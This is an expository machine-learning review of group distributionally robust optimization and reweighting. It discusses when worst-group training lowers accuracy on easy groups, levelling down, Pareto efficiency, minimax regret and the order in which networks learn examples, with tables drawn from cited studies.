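On MultiNLI, upweighting lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. It gives all six groups equal influence, so each training pair in the smallest group, entailment with negation, counts about 23 times as much as under ERM. Pairs in the three groups without negation count 0.5 to 0.6 times as much. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasized the rare group and hurt the others.

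Too little weight probably doesn't explain upweighting's poor worst-group accuracy, because neutral pairs with negation, which tend to be the worst group for standard models, count about 17 times as much as under ERM. Fixed weights keep emphasizing a small group even after the network has learned its training examples, whereas group DRO can shift weight to other groups. Group DRO had nearly the same average accuracy as upweighting here, but its worst-group accuracy was 12.9 points higher.

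### Classes of equal size

Easy groups can also lose accuracy when all groups are the same size. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reweighted the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which have equal numbers of images. Their ordinary network was 92.9% accurate overall but 83.7% accurate on cats, the hardest class. They attribute this to the similarity between cats and dogs, so the difficulty does not come from a shortage of examples.

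Their method starts with a weight of 1 for every class. After each pass through the data, a class's weight rises by 0.05 if its accuracy is at or below the overall accuracy, and falls by 0.05 if it is above. This resembles group DRO, but the weights respond to accuracy instead of loss and always change by the same amount. The method reduced the gap between the overall accuracy and the worst class's accuracy from about 9 points to less than 3, but overall accuracy fell to 91.1%.

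The ten classes are equally large, so overall accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies. Accuracy on cats must have risen by at least 4.4 points, to 88.1% or more. Since overall accuracy still fell by 1.8 points, the other nine classes must have lost at least 2.5 points on average.

Benz and colleagues also tried fixed weights that favored only cats. The average for the other nine classes in this table is calculated from the two published accuracies.

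| Weight on cats | Cats | Other nine classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| 10 | 84.1 | 91.5 | 90.8 |
| 20 | 84.6 | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| 50 | 93.1 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| 100 | 97.0 | 56.9 | 60.9 |

A weight of 20 raised accuracy on cats by less than 1 point and lowered accuracy on the other classes by more than 4. A weight of 100 raised accuracy on cats by 13 points and lowered it on the other classes by 37. Such a weight penalizes missing a cat far more than wrongly calling another animal a cat, so the network probably labeled many doubtful images "cat". The adaptive method had higher accuracy on cats and higher overall accuracy than a fixed weight of 10 or 20.

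The adaptive method had a larger effect on networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to cause errors. In these networks, the gap between overall accuracy and worst-class accuracy shrank from about 30 points to about 10. Overall accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78.9% to 75.0%.

### Eight training images in a group

The standard datasets have at least 56 training examples in every group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO with far fewer. They used five image datasets, each with two classes and a shortcut:

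- Squares consists of synthetic images. The label depends on the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling asks whether a person is smiling. The shortcut is the opacity of an added watermark.
- CelebA Blond uses hair color as the label and gender as the shortcut.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of healthy tissue and breast cancer. They come from two hospitals whose images differ in color, and this color is the shortcut.
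- Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The shortcut is the follicle's size.

Every dataset except Follicles has a symmetric and an asymmetric version, each with 800 training images. In the symmetric version, each class has a minority group of eight images that contradict the shortcut, while in the asymmetric version only one class does. Follicles has 1,205 training images, including 93 in its smallest group.

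Delzer and Bender started every method from the same ERM network, so group DRO continued training a model that was already trained. This probably reduced group DRO's gains, since the network's training loss was often already close to zero. They report average-group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the four groups' accuracies, so a group of eight images counts as much as a group of 392.

| Dataset | Average group: ERM | Average group: group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: group DRO |
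|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 61.3 | 1.8 | 50.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 58.8 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 56.3 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 64.0 | 1.0 | 42.7 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.0 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.2 | 40.6 | 43.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.6 | 9.2 | 53.9 |
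| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.0 | 42.1 | 75.6 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.2 | 48.1 | 66.7 |

Group DRO raised average-group accuracy on all nine versions and worst-group accuracy on all but symmetric CelebA Smiling. That exception may be partly due to chance. Worst-group accuracy was 4.8% in the original experiment but 40.8% when the researchers repeated it with less accurate group labels from an automatic method. They chose the final model using a validation set with only two images from each minority group, so one image could change which model they chose.

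The largest loss for easy groups was on symmetric Squares. The original network relied almost entirely on the background and classified nearly all images in the two majority groups correctly. Delzer and Bender report that group DRO got about half of the minority images right but lowered accuracy in the majority groups. The four group accuracies in their table add up to about 245, and accuracy in each minority group is at least 50.3%, so the two majority groups can average at most 72%. That is a loss of more than 25 points in groups that make up 98% of the training data. Another method in the study, which removes the shortcut from the network's internal features, improved accuracy in the minority groups without such a loss.

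On asymmetric Squares, the researchers describe accuracy in the majority groups as still high, but it fell somewhat. If the group of eight was the worst under ERM, the other three groups averaged 86.8% before group DRO and at most 83.2% afterward. The same calculation gives a loss of at least 3.7 points on asymmetric Camelyon17 and at least 7.8 on asymmetric CelebA Smiling. It does not imply any loss on asymmetric CelebA Blond, but group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there by only 2.4 points.

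### Groups that do not match the shortcut

Worst-group training can also fail to help when the developer chooses the wrong groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, trained 306 models on handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity faces and online comments. Each example had a label, a shortcut attribute and a second attribute. In the X-rays, for instance, the label was fluid around the lungs, the shortcut was a pacemaker and the second attribute was the patient's sex.

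The shortcut agreed with the label for 95% of training examples with one value of the second attribute and 80% of those with the other. This difference can produce a gap in accuracy between, say, men and women, even though sex is not the cause. In the test data every combination was equally common, so the shortcut did not help predict the label.

The next table gives test accuracy for the two groups defined by the second attribute, averaged over group DRO and balanced sampling. The better-off group's accuracy is the published worst accuracy plus the published gap.

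| Groups used in training | Worse-off group | Better-off group |
|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 70.5 | 76.9 |
| second attribute | 69.4 | 76.6 |
| second attribute and label | 69.9 | 77.3 |
| random groups | 69.3 | 76.8 |
| shortcut and label | 77.9 | 81.1 |
| shortcut, label and second attribute | 79.2 | 81.2 |

Using the second attribute to close the gap made both groups perform slightly worse than under ERM. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the averages alone are weak evidence of harm. But Alloula and colleagues found that grouping by the second attribute lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 combinations of dataset and method, including two methods that do not use reweighting.

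Reweighting by the second attribute fails because all members of a group gain or lose weight together. Whatever the weights, between 80% and 95% of the total weight stays on examples that follow the shortcut, although only 50% of test examples do. Reweighting groups defined by both the shortcut and the label can bring the share down to 50%.

With those groups, the better-off group also gained about 4 points, because it too contained examples on which the shortcut fails. The gain was measured on balanced test data, so accuracy may still have fallen on the examples for which the shortcut works, which make up most of the training data.

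The groups do not have to match the shortcut exactly. When half of the shortcut-and-label group assignments were noisy, accuracy in the worse-off group was still 74.1%. In an earlier CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, producing 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

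### Dialects in a safety filter

Worst-group training sometimes barely lowers accuracy on easy groups. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) studied filters that block harmful requests to image generators. One existing filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, but 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English. They retrained a filter of this type on data that was at least 97.5% Standard American English, with the rest divided among five other dialects. Each combination of dialect and label (harmful or harmless) was one of 12 groups.

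To separate two parts of group DRO, they also included a comparison method that sampled equally from all 12 groups but still minimized the ordinary average loss. The figures are means over ten training runs.

| Share of Standard American English | Method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | ERM | 99.91 | 99.12 |
| | balanced sampling | 99.99 | 99.91 |
| | group DRO | 100.00 | 99.95 |
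| 99.5% | ERM | 97.72 | 84.58 |
| | balanced sampling | 98.70 | 90.79 |
| | group DRO | 98.73 | 91.50 |

When 97.5% of the training prompts were in Standard American English, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 99.95%, so no group can have lost more than 0.05 points. At 99.5%, the training data had only about 20 prompts in the other dialects, or two per group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 6.9 points, of which 6.2 came from balanced sampling alone. The standard deviation between runs was about 17 points, so the extra 0.7 points may be due to chance.

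The test data contains every prompt in all six varieties, so Standard American English accounts for only a sixth of the average. Performance on it could have fallen even though the average at 99.5% is higher.

Easy groups probably lost little accuracy because one model could handle every group almost perfectly. Even ERM reached 99.95% worst-group accuracy when the training data was balanced. The task may also have been unusually easy. The harmful prompts came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from a collection of photo captions, so the filter could have learned to tell them apart by style as well as content.

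### The missing figures for easy groups

None of the recent studies above gives the accuracy of every training group in its main results for group DRO. Delzer and Bender report the average and worst accuracy of four groups, Kim and colleagues report the average and worst of 12, and Alloula and colleagues report accuracy only for the groups defined by the second attribute and the shortcut. Papers that propose new methods often leave out the full set of group accuracies too. The main metrics in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) are worst-group and average accuracy, and the main results table in *SAGE* has only these two. These examples do not establish how common the omission is across the field.

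*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports accuracy only on minority groups. It calls majority-group accuracy "highly misleading" because a model can score well on the majority by using the shortcut. This is a good reason not to rank methods by majority-group accuracy, but that figure is still needed to measure how much accuracy a method loses on the majority groups.

Average accuracy is a poor substitute for accuracy on the easy groups, partly because papers may calculate it differently. In *SAGE*, group DRO has a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% and an average of 92.0% on Waterbirds. If the average is weighted by the training proportions, accuracy on landbirds on land is at most 92.8%. If it is a plain average over the test photographs, roughly 38% of which show landbirds on land, the limit is about 95%. The tuned ERM model from 2019 scored at least 96.5% on this group, so the loss is at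 least 3.7 points in the first case and at least 1 point in the second.

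## Necessary trade-offs and avoidable losses

A drop in accuracy on an easy group may be necessary for a gain on a hard one, or it may be avoidable. Comparing group DRO with ERM isn't enough to tell which, because a third model might match group DRO on the hard group and do better on the easy one.

### Pareto improvements between groups

Model B is a Pareto improvement on model A if B's loss is no higher on any group and lower on at least one. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) calls a model Pareto efficient if no other choice of parameters is a Pareto improvement on it.

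Choosing between two efficient models with different group losses involves a real trade-off, because switching from one to the other helps some group only by hurting another. Levelling down means lowering a better-off group's performance without improving a worse-off group's, and the resulting model is not efficient.

Suppose ERM is right on 98% of the easy group and 40% of the hard one, while group DRO is right on 90% and 80%. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. If a third model reaches 96% and 80%, six of the eight points that the easy group lost under group DRO were avoidable. Whether a loss is avoidable depends on which models can be trained, so more data or a better training method can make a previously unavoidable loss avoidable.

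### Three premises behind the trade-off

The argument that worst-group training must reduce accuracy on easy groups has three premises: the model cannot fit all groups at once, the groups need different decisions, and giving more weight to one group leaves less for another.

The premise about fit holds for simple models. In *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, Słowik and Bottou (2022) trained a linear classifier on data with a majority group and a minority group. With ERM, accuracy was 97% on the majority and 58% on the minority. Worst-group training lowered majority accuracy by 14 points, to 83%, and raised minority accuracy by 24 points, to 82%.

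A large network can fit every group's training data, as Sagawa and colleagues' networks did. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) splits the error of such a network into noise, bias and variance. Bias is close to zero, and the paper sets noise to zero because most image datasets record only one label per picture. The difference in test error between two groups then comes almost entirely from variance, which more varied data can reduce for one group without raising it for the other. This argument no longer holds when regularization stops the network from fitting all the training data, and group DRO usually needs that regularization to work.

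Some groups need different decisions for the same input. Piratla and colleagues simulated three groups with the same kind of inputs but different labelling rules, each rotated by 30 degrees from the one before. The two outer rules disagree on a third of all inputs. The model is not given the group an input comes from, so on those inputs it must be wrong for one group or the other, however much data or capacity it has. Its error rates on the two outer groups therefore add up to at least a third, and its worst-group error is at least a sixth, which the middle rule achieves.

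In Waterbirds, a model that looks only at the bird can be right in all four groups. The background helps when the bird is hard to see. In the training set, 98% of birds on land are landbirds, so "landbird" is the best guess for an unclear photograph with a land background. A model that correctly identifies more of the unclear waterbirds on land will probably misclassify some unclear landbirds on land. How much accuracy landbirds on land, the easy group, must lose depends on how many photographs the network can't classify from the bird alone.

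The premise about attention is the weakest, since what a network learns from one group often helps it with another. Zietlow and colleagues tested this on CelebA by generating extra training images, each a blend of similar faces with the same label. They started from 10,000 real images and averaged the results over 32 labels, such as "smiling". Adding images without targeting either gender raised overall accuracy from 89.41% to 89.58% and accuracy on the worse-off gender from 85.68% to 85.91%. Targeting the worse-off gender raised accuracy on that gender only slightly more, to 85.93%. The gains are small, but improving accuracy on the worse-off gender did not require lowering overall accuracy.

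A trade-off appeared with four groups defined by gender and label, as in the standard tests of group DRO. With 160,000 real images, untargeted additions barely changed worst-group accuracy (61.7% to 61.8%). Targeted additions raised it to 68.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. A likely reason is that each of these groups contains only one label. A model that becomes more likely to answer "blond" classifies more blond men correctly but more non-blond men incorrectly. If all men form one group, these changes partly cancel out in that group's accuracy.

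### What the largest loss leaves out

Even where no trade-off exists, the worst-group objective allows levelling down. Suppose no model can get the hard group's loss below 0.50, and two models reach that limit. The table compares them for groups of equal size.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on easy group | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Loss on hard group | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average loss (ERM) | 0.275 | 0.475 |
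| Largest loss (group DRO) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap between groups | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Models A and B both have a loss of 0.50 on the hard group, but A has a lower loss on the easy group, so it is a Pareto improvement on B. ERM's objective is clearly lower for A, while group DRO's objective is the same for both because it counts only the worst group's loss. Group DRO's weight update doesn't favor A either, because it raises the easy group's weight relative to the hard group's only when the easy group's loss exceeds 0.50.

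Regularization can push a network toward model B, though the tie alone does not. A penalty on parameter size breaks the tie in favor of the model with smaller parameters, which is often the less confident one. The easy group may keep its accuracy, because a loss of 0.45 corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the correct label on a typical example. The model still classifies that example correctly, but with less margin for error on new data.

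A worst-group solution is Pareto efficient if it is the only one, because any Pareto improvement on it would be a second solution. Convex group losses don't guarantee efficiency on their own, although Tanji and colleagues state that they do. For example, suppose the hard group's loss is always 0.5 and the easy group's is $\theta^2$. Both losses are convex, and every $\theta$ between about −0.7 and 0.7 minimizes the larger loss, but only $\theta = 0$ is efficient.

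Label noise creates exactly this kind of floor, which was about 0.50 in the earlier simulation with 20% of labels flipped. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, write the problem out for squared error. If $h(X)$ is the model's prediction and $h_0(X)$ is the true average label for input $X$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(X)-Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(X)-h_0(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

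The last term, the noise, is constant for a single population, so minimizing the loss also brings the model as close as possible to $h_0$. The noise can differ across groups, so the noisiest group can have the largest loss even when the model's predictions for it are nearly perfect.

Inherent difficulty has the same effect. Słowik and Bottou give the example of a group whose pictures come from bad cameras. Worst-group training can then improve performance slightly on those pictures while making it far worse on all other groups, until it is about as poor on them too.

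Piratla and colleagues measured the damage from label noise by training an 18-layer network on handwritten digits with flipped labels in one group. On clean test labels, group DRO's accuracy was 86.0% on average and 85.9% on the worst group. Their own method's accuracy was 88.9% on average and 88.8% on the worst group. Since group DRO was almost equally accurate on every group, and their method's worst-group accuracy was higher than group DRO's average, their method was very probably a Pareto improvement over group DRO.

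### Methods that reward a smaller gap

Many fairness methods aim for equal error rates, and model B does better than model A by that standard. These methods can therefore reward levelling down, while the worst-group objective neither rewards nor penalizes it.

*Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) modifies group DRO by applying it separately within each class and allowing group weights to fall below zero. A negative weight directly penalizes good performance on the better-off group. For two groups, the weights are $\tfrac12 \pm \tfrac12\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is chosen in advance. With $\rho = 1.44$, the hard group's weight is 1.1 and the easy group's is −0.1. Model A then scores 0.545 and model B 0.505, so the method would choose B. In the paper's experiment on predicting reoffending, the better-off group's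 weight was negative for part of the training.

Zietlow and colleagues tested seven fairness methods on CelebA, with men and women as the groups, and compared each method with an otherwise similar network trained without it. The next table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over 13 labels. The last column is for the gap between the two groups' detection rates. A group's detection rate is the share of its faces with an attribute that the model recognizes as having it.

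| Method | Accuracy, better-off group | Accuracy, worse-off group | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| weighting | −0.31 | −0.46 | −7.5 |
| domain discriminative | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.1 |
| domain independent | −0.62 | −0.59 | −5.6 |
| adversarial | −0.51 | −1.44 | +3.7 |
| debiasing with generated images | −0.43 | −0.29 | −3.4 |
| fairness penalty | −0.04 | −2.28 | −8.8 |
| FairMixup | −3.43 | −5.08 | −4.4 |

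All seven methods lowered accuracy on the worse-off group, and six of them also lowered it on the better-off group. Yet six of the seven reduced the gap in detection rates, which is often used to judge whether such methods succeed. The fairness penalty, for example, narrowed this gap because detection fell more for the better-served gender (from 73.9% to 56.1%) than for the other (from 61.3% to 52.3%). The accuracy gap widened in five of the seven cases.

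Several of these differences are small, and none of the seven methods is group DRO. Weighting is the most similar to the upweighting in earlier sections, and its losses were under half a point. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by their worst-group error, because a method cannot lower that error by making every group worse.

The problem also occurs outside neural networks. Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regression models on US employment data and added a fairness penalty of varying strength. On all three samples they tried, the penalty led to models with higher losses for both men and women than another model could achieve. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes a system that Meta adopted under a legal settlement. The system reduced differences in who saw certain ads, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so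 fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is rarely justifiable. In cancer screening, for instance, lowering the detection rate for the better-off group means missing cancers without benefiting anyone in the other group. They add that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, can add to stigma, and fails the purpose of equality law, which is to improve the position of disadvantaged people. They propose instead a minimum rate for every group, such as a minimum detection rate, so that compliance requires raising the rates of groups below it.

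The philosophical objection to levelling down covers only losses that do not cause a gain elsewhere. A stricter rule would protect easy groups from real trade-offs too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which discusses this objection, suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group. If the baseline were each group's accuracy under ERM, the rule would exclude levelling down. It would also exclude the linear classifier that raised minority accuracy from 58% to 82%, because majority accuracy fell below its 97% baseline.

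### When the worst outcome matters most

A defender of group DRO can reply that a high loss is just as bad for the people who bear it, whatever its cause. A wrong diagnosis harms a patient just as much when it results from a blurred scan. If the worst outcome matters most, a small gain for the worst-off group may be worth a large loss for others, even when noise or difficulty limits that gain.

This supports real trade-offs in favor of the hard group, but it gives no reason to choose model B over model A, since the hard group gains nothing from B. Hastings and colleagues describe a version of the objective, proposed by Diana and colleagues in 2021, that keeps the hard group's priority and breaks such ties. It first minimizes the worst group's loss, then, among the solutions that achieve this, minimizes the second-worst group's loss, and so on, so here it would choose model A.

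But exact ties are rare in practice. If model B had a loss of 0.499 on the hard group, this rule would select B, reducing the loss on the hard group by 0.001 but increasing it on the easy group by 0.40. Avoiding this requires setting a threshold below which gains on the hard group are ignored.

### Subtracting the loss each group could reach

A more common repair subtracts a reference value $r_g$ from each group's loss:

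$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \big\{ L_g(\theta) - r_g \big\}$$

Słowik and Bottou call these values calibration terms. Their recommended procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the groups at risk.
2. For each group separately, find the best performance that the chosen kind of model can reach.
3. Decide whether those results are acceptable. If they are not, find out why before using worst-group training at all.
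4. Train a single model with the best losses as the reference values.
5. Deploy it on a trial basis, look for groups that it serves badly, and repeat the steps if a new one turns up.

With references of 0.05 for the easy group and 0.50 for the hard group, model A has zero excess loss on both groups, while model B has an excess loss of 0.40 on the easy group, so the objective is now lower for model A. When the reference $r_g$ is the lowest loss that group $g$ could reach, the method is called minimax regret.

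In the unequal-noise example from *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, the model must predict one number for two groups. The true value is always 0.1 in the clean group, and 0 or 1 with equal chance in the noisy group. The model can predict only 0.3 or 0.6. The squared errors of these predictions are 0.04 and 0.25 on the clean group, and 0.29 and 0.26 on the noisy group. Minimizing raw worst-group loss gives 0.6, which lowers the noisy group's error by 0.03 but raises the clean group's by 0.21. Both predictions are Pareto efficient, so this is a trade-off, but a poor one, and minimizing the worst-group regret gives 0.3 instead.

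After subtraction, the objective is still insensitive to groups below the maximum, but the maximum is now taken over excess losses instead of losses, as a second example from the same paper shows. The small difference in that example is set to 0.01 here.

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Excess, group 1 | Excess, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
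| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Minimax regret selects model 2 because its largest excess loss is 0.50, compared with 0.51 for model 3. Yet switching to model 3 would lower group 2's loss by 0.50 and raise group 1's by 0.01. Raw worst-group loss selects model 3.

The method also needs good reference values, which can be hard to get. A large network trained on one group alone can memorize its labels, including the noise, so its training loss is near zero and the reference has to come from held-out data. In Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, every group contains only one label, so a model trained on one group can reach zero loss by always predicting that label. All the references are then zero, and the method is the same as ordinary group DRO.

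Finding the references takes at least one extra training run per group. Hastings and colleagues avoid this for squared error by training a second model, $f$, to look for systematic errors in the first, $h$. For each group, $f$ maximizes the average of $2(Y-h(X))f(X) - f(X)^2$. Random noise in $Y$ averages out because $f$ sees only $X$. The best $f$ is $h_0 - h$, and the maximum is the mean squared distance between $h$ and $h_0$, without the noise term. The second model must be flexible enough to find the errors, but if it is too flexible, it could fit the noise in a limited training set. On CelebA the method was faster than minimax regret and performed about as well. Extra conditions can make regret even harder to compute. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) shows that the problem becomes NP-hard when the user limits the possible test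 mixtures with general convex constraints, which means no efficient general method is known.

### A medical test of excess loss

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* tested the idea in 2026 on patients who had undergone different medical tests. The researchers estimated a reference loss for each group by repeatedly training models on some of the patients and measuring the loss on the rest. They lowered this estimate by a margin for uncertainty, because a reference that is too high would hide a group's need for improvement.

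In one experiment, models predicted cardiovascular disease in a US health survey using different information for each of three groups, so the references ranged from 0.251 to 0.323. The method that subtracts these references had a worst-group excess loss of 0.278, compared with 0.299 for REMIND, which trains on raw worst-group loss. Its worst-group accuracy was also higher, at 64.5% compared with 62.8%. But the published gaps between groups imply that its accuracy on the best-off group was lower, at 71.9% compared with 75.1%. The two methods also differ in network design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of subtracting the references.

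With the survey's original groups, whose references were closer together, ordinary group DRO on the information shared by all groups had a lower worst-group loss (0.523 compared with 0.548).

The method did worse than its rivals on heart patients from four hospitals when each hospital had different information. Its worst-group excess loss was 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the others. The researchers suspect that unreliable references were the cause. The Swiss hospital had only 123 patients, and the margin for uncertainty lowered its reference from 0.237 to 0.027. Subtracting a reference so close to zero leaves almost the raw loss, which the method was meant to replace. The researchers also found that another part of the method, which pulls the groups' internal representations together, raised the excess loss in this setting.

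### Training on the group that helps the others

Piratla and colleagues' method needs no reference values. It gives more weight to groups whose training also reduces the loss on other groups. Write $v_i$ for the gradient of group $i$'s loss. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every group.
2. Give each group a score, $s_i = v_i \cdot \sum_j v_j$. This is roughly how fast the total of all the group losses falls when the model takes a small step on group $i$.
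3. Update the weights as group DRO does, but with the score $s_i$ in place of the loss.
4. Update the model with the weighted sum of the gradients.

In the simulation with rotated rules, the gradients at the start of training point roughly in the directions of the three rules, 30 degrees apart. If each gradient has length 1, the outer groups score $1 + \cos 30° + \cos 60° \approx 2.37$ and the middle group scores $1 + 2\cos 30° \approx 2.73$. The method therefore trained mostly on the middle group, whose rule is the best compromise. Group DRO divided its weight between the outer groups, one of which had only two training examples. Group DRO's worst-group test loss was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the new method.

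The same scores reduce the influence of label noise. Flipping 20% of a group's labels shrinks its average gradient at the start of training to about 60% of its original length, because the gradients from the wrong labels point the opposite way. The group's score falls in proportion, even though its loss is high. In the noise simulation, worst-group test loss was 0.25 with these scores and 0.35 with group DRO.

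On Waterbirds, the method beat group DRO in the same study on both average accuracy (91.3% compared with 90.1%) and worst-group accuracy (88.9% compared with 85.0%), so some of group DRO's accuracy loss there was probably avoidable. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 3.9 points higher than group DRO's, and its average accuracy was 0.4 points lower. On MultiNLI, the two methods were about level.

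Piratla and colleagues also used four datasets from WILDS, a collection of tests based on real changes in data, such as new hospitals or regions. Group DRO did worse than ERM in four of five evaluations. Their new method stayed closer to ERM in three of those four and slightly exceeded it in the other. In the fifth, on toxic comments, worst-group accuracy was 56.0% for ERM, 70.0% for group DRO and 69.1% for the new method. Many of the differences are within the variation between runs.

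The method requires group labels for the training data and a gradient for every group at each step. Its convergence guarantee is for the unweighted mean of the group losses, so the worst-group loss may remain high. It can also reduce the weight of a hard group that needs different decisions from the other groups. If two groups have a gradient of 1 and a third has −1, their scores are 1, 1 and −1, and the third group loses weight however high its loss is. The version used in the experiments also scales the scores by the group losses, so such a group can still gain weight if its loss is much higher than the others'.

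## Which patterns networks learn first, and how weights change the order

Weights also change the order in which a network learns its examples. Under ordinary training, this order is fairly predictable and depends on how often a pattern occurs and how hard it is to learn.

### Measuring when a network learns an example

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (*When Do Curricula Work?*, 2020) define an example's learned iteration as the first pass through the data from which the network classifies it correctly until training ends. If a network gets an image right on passes 3 and 4, wrong on pass 5, and right from pass 6 to the end, the learned iteration is 6. This excludes lucky guesses early in training. Baldock and colleagues use a variant that checks for the network's own final answer instead of the correct label, so it also covers images that the network never gets right.

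To compare two networks, researchers rank the examples by learned iteration in each and calculate the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Wu and colleagues did this for 142 combinations of architecture and training procedure on CIFAR-10. Networks of the same type learned the images in similar orders. The orders for convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, were more similar to each other than to those for fully connected networks, whose architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbors.

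Two other measures of difficulty gave similar rankings: the loss after ten passes, and how often networks trained without an image classify it correctly. But after 180 passes, one network's training loss no longer matched the other measures, probably because the network had memorized nearly all of its training data. Training loss therefore indicates the order of learning only if it is recorded early.

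Language models also tend to learn tasks in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models of different sizes and families on 91 small tasks at successive points in training, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The rank correlation between models' learning orders averaged 0.81. Copying text came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. The agreement did not hold when they instead set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best accuracy.

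### Showing hard images first

The architecture does not fix the order in which a network learns examples. Wu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 images by difficulty, trained a network on the hardest fifth first, and did not give it the full set until 80% of the way through training. The network learned the hard images sooner than usual. A network that started with the easiest fifth learned the images in much the usual order.

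This intervention is extreme because it withholds most of the easy images for most of the training. Reweighting still uses every image and changes only how much each one counts.

### Why common classes come first

In ordinary training, every example pulls the parameters in the direction that reduces its own loss, and a large class has more examples pulling. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, worked out when this makes a model worse on a rare class. Write $v_c$ and $v_r$ for the common and rare classes' contributions to the gradient. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the rare class's loss by about

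$$-\eta\, \lVert v_r \rVert^2 \,(1 + C\cos\alpha), \qquad C = \frac{\lVert v_c\rVert}{\lVert v_r\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two contributions. If they are equally long, the rare class's loss falls unless they point in exactly opposite directions. If the common class has 60 times as many examples, $C$ starts at about 60, and the loss falls only if the angle is less than about 91 degrees. Early in training the angle is often larger, because making one label more likely makes the other less likely.

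In an experiment with this imbalance, the network's accuracy rose to 100% on the common class and dropped to zero on the rare class during the first pass. Francazi and colleagues call this the minority initial drop. Rescaling the two classes' gradient contributions to the same length prevented the drop when every step used the full dataset. This was not enough with small batches, because each batch contains few rare examples and the direction of their average gradient is noisy. Sampling rare examples more often increases their contribution and also reduces this noise. So although upweighting and oversampling are equivalent on average, they can differ early in training.

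*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes the same stage in terms of predictions. A network first learns to make the same prediction for every input, based on how common each label is. With two classes of 100 images and two of 10, the constant prediction that minimizes cross-entropy gives each common class a probability of 45.5% and each rare class 4.5%, so the network assigns images from the rare classes to the common ones. Weighting examples in inverse proportion to class size changes this prediction to 25% for every class, which removes the initial bias.

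Class imbalance alone does not always delay learning of the rare class. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained networks on 30 datasets with a common and a rare class. Accuracy on the common class reached at least 99% within three passes through the data, while accuracy on the rare class usually fell to zero before recovering. But in one dataset with an imbalance of 110 to 1, the classes were so well separated that the network learned both at the same rate. The number of rare examples also mattered. A dataset with seven rare examples showed the drop, while a larger mammography dataset with similar class overlap and slightly greater imbalance did not.

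### Frequency times strength

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, combine frequency and difficulty in one formula. They analyze a linear network that learns several tasks at once but has room for only a limited number of features. The features it keeps are those with the highest utility,

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\, \lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the frequency of task $k$ and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of its feature $j$, meaning how much of the task's loss the feature removes. They expect training to pick up features in the same order. A complex task spreads its strength over many features, so each has a low utility.

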